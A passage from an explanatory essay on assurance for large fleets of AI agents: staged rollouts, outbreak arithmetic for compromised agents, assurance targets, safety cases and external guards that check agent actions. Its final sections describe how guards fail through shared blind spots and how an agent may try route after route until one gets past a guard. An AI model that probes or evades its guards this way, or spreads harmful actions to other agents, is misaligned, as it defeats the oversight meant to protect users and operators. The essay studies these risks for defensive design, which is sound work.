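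A staged rollout, in which only some agents receive an update at first, lowers g. Nagaraj and Lee mention it as an application of the formula to a fleet of coding agents. If a tenth of the fleet gets the update first, the expected shortfall falls from 0.304 to 0.039, but only until the rest of the fleet gets it. The lasting benefit comes from finding the fault during the first stage and stopping the rollout. A fault that needs a rare trigger, such as a market crash, could stay hidden until every agent has the update.

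Running agents on several different models would also lower g, but agents that exchange messages can still spread a problem. Suppose a compromised agent passes the problem to an average of 0.8 others through shared passwords and tools. Each case then leads to fewer than one more on average, so the outbreak dies out, and an engineer who checked only the passwords and tools would judge the fleet safe. If the agent also persuades an average of 0.4 others to take the same harmful action, each case leads to an average of 1.2 more, and a single compromised agent can set off an outbreak that reaches 31% of a large fleet.

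### How much assurance to ask for

The table applies Bloomfield and Rushby's tentative scale, from weak to exceptional assurance, to 10,000 agents that run all year, to show roughly what strict targets would involve. The last column shows how long the agents would have to run without a failure to support each rate at 95% confidence.

| Level | Failures per hour | Expected failures | Running time needed |
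|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10^-3 | 88,000 a year | 18 minutes |
| Modest | 10^-6 | 88 a year | 12 days |
| Strong | 10^-9 | 1 in 11 years | 34 years |
| Exceptional | 10^-12 | 1 in 11,000 years | 34,000 years |

Even the shorter times are too optimistic, because copies of one model that work in the same conditions don't provide independent evidence.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have therefore turned to safety cases, another name for assurance cases. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. At that point there is no finished model to test, so the evidence would have to come from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's abilities and the controls around the training run.

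Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case could justify. They examined a small fragment of an existing outline of an argument that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" because the model lacks the ability to help attackers. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to be true. If doubts about the components are independent, overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each, so reaching 95% overall required 99.3% in each (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95).

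If each component had 95% confidence, overall confidence would be only 70%. A full safety case with 100 such components would need 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. As with aircraft software, the 5% doubt would outweigh any very small failure rate in the claim.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors can reach 99.3% confidence on questions about future events, such as what attackers will manage to do with a model. They note that a different structure might help. For instance, two independent arguments for the same claim, each with 90% confidence, would together give 99%. But it is hard to show that two arguments about one model are independent, since both might rely on the same tests.

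They also tried having language models simulate the experts who estimate these probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and the models may all overlook the same things.

Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard that specifies how much assurance frontier AI needs, the way DO-178C does for aircraft software and ISO 26262 does for cars. Developers have to decide for themselves when they have done enough.

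A numerical target would be clearer than a phrase like "unacceptable cyber risk", which might mean one serious attack a year to one reader and one a century to another. The target can also be tightened as the number of agents grows.

The objection to a strict target is that nobody can yet verify one for an AI model. A developer could put 10^-9 in a safety case based on expert opinion, and the number would look more certain than it is. Aviation engineers can't verify their target for software either, but unlike AI developers, they can trace code to requirements and draw on a record of decades of flying.

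The objection is strong against using a number as proof of safety, but weaker against using one to design the system. If tests can show only that the model's rate of harmful actions is below 10^-3, and the target is 10^-7, engineers can work out that other safeguards must stop all but one in 10,000 of those actions.

### Simpler safeguards around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building those safeguards outside the model and treating the model itself as untrusted. A guard, like a robotaxi's safety monitor, checks each action before it takes effect and blocks the dangerous ones. If an agent attempts a harmful action λ times per hour and the guard misses a proportion q of them, harm occurs at a rate of

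λ × q

With λ at 10^-3 and q at 10^-4, the rate of harmful actions is 10^-7 per agent-hour, or about nine a year across 10,000 agents. Testing can support a q that low, as it can for a nuclear protection system. A second, independent guard that misses one in 100 harmful actions would cut the rate to 10^-9.

The multiplication fails if the guards share a weakness. If 1% of harmful actions get past every guard, for example because they look like routine maintenance, harm occurs at 10^-5 per agent per hour however many guards there are. The 10,000 agents would then carry out nearly 900 harmful actions a year.

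Guards work best when engineers can state exactly what to forbid. Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit or send large payments to a person for approval, and engineers can check that software by conventional methods. Ordinary software can also check some answers that only AI could find. But general-purpose agents write reports, negotiate and answer customers, and no simple rule separates good work from bad. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking such work will probably take more AI. They want the checker to be different from the model it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. In their longer report, they suggest guarding an AI checker with a series of simpler systems, ending with software that engineers fully understand.

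Their 2025 paper goes further and argues that developers should stop trying to align models (make the models themselves behave safely) because nobody understands well enough how they work. The case for guards doesn't require giving up on alignment. If the guard catches the same share of harmful actions, a model that attempts them a tenth as often makes the whole system ten times safer.

A more capable model may also be harder to guard. An agent looking for a way to finish its task may try one route after another until it finds one the guard misses. If the guard misses one attempt in 10,000 at random, the agent has a 63% chance of getting through within 10,000 attempts. Stopping the agent after the first blocked attempt would prevent this, though false alarms would sometimes stop it needlessly. A needless stop does little harm when the agent is drafting a report, but an agent that controls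 a chemical plant may have no safe way to stop.
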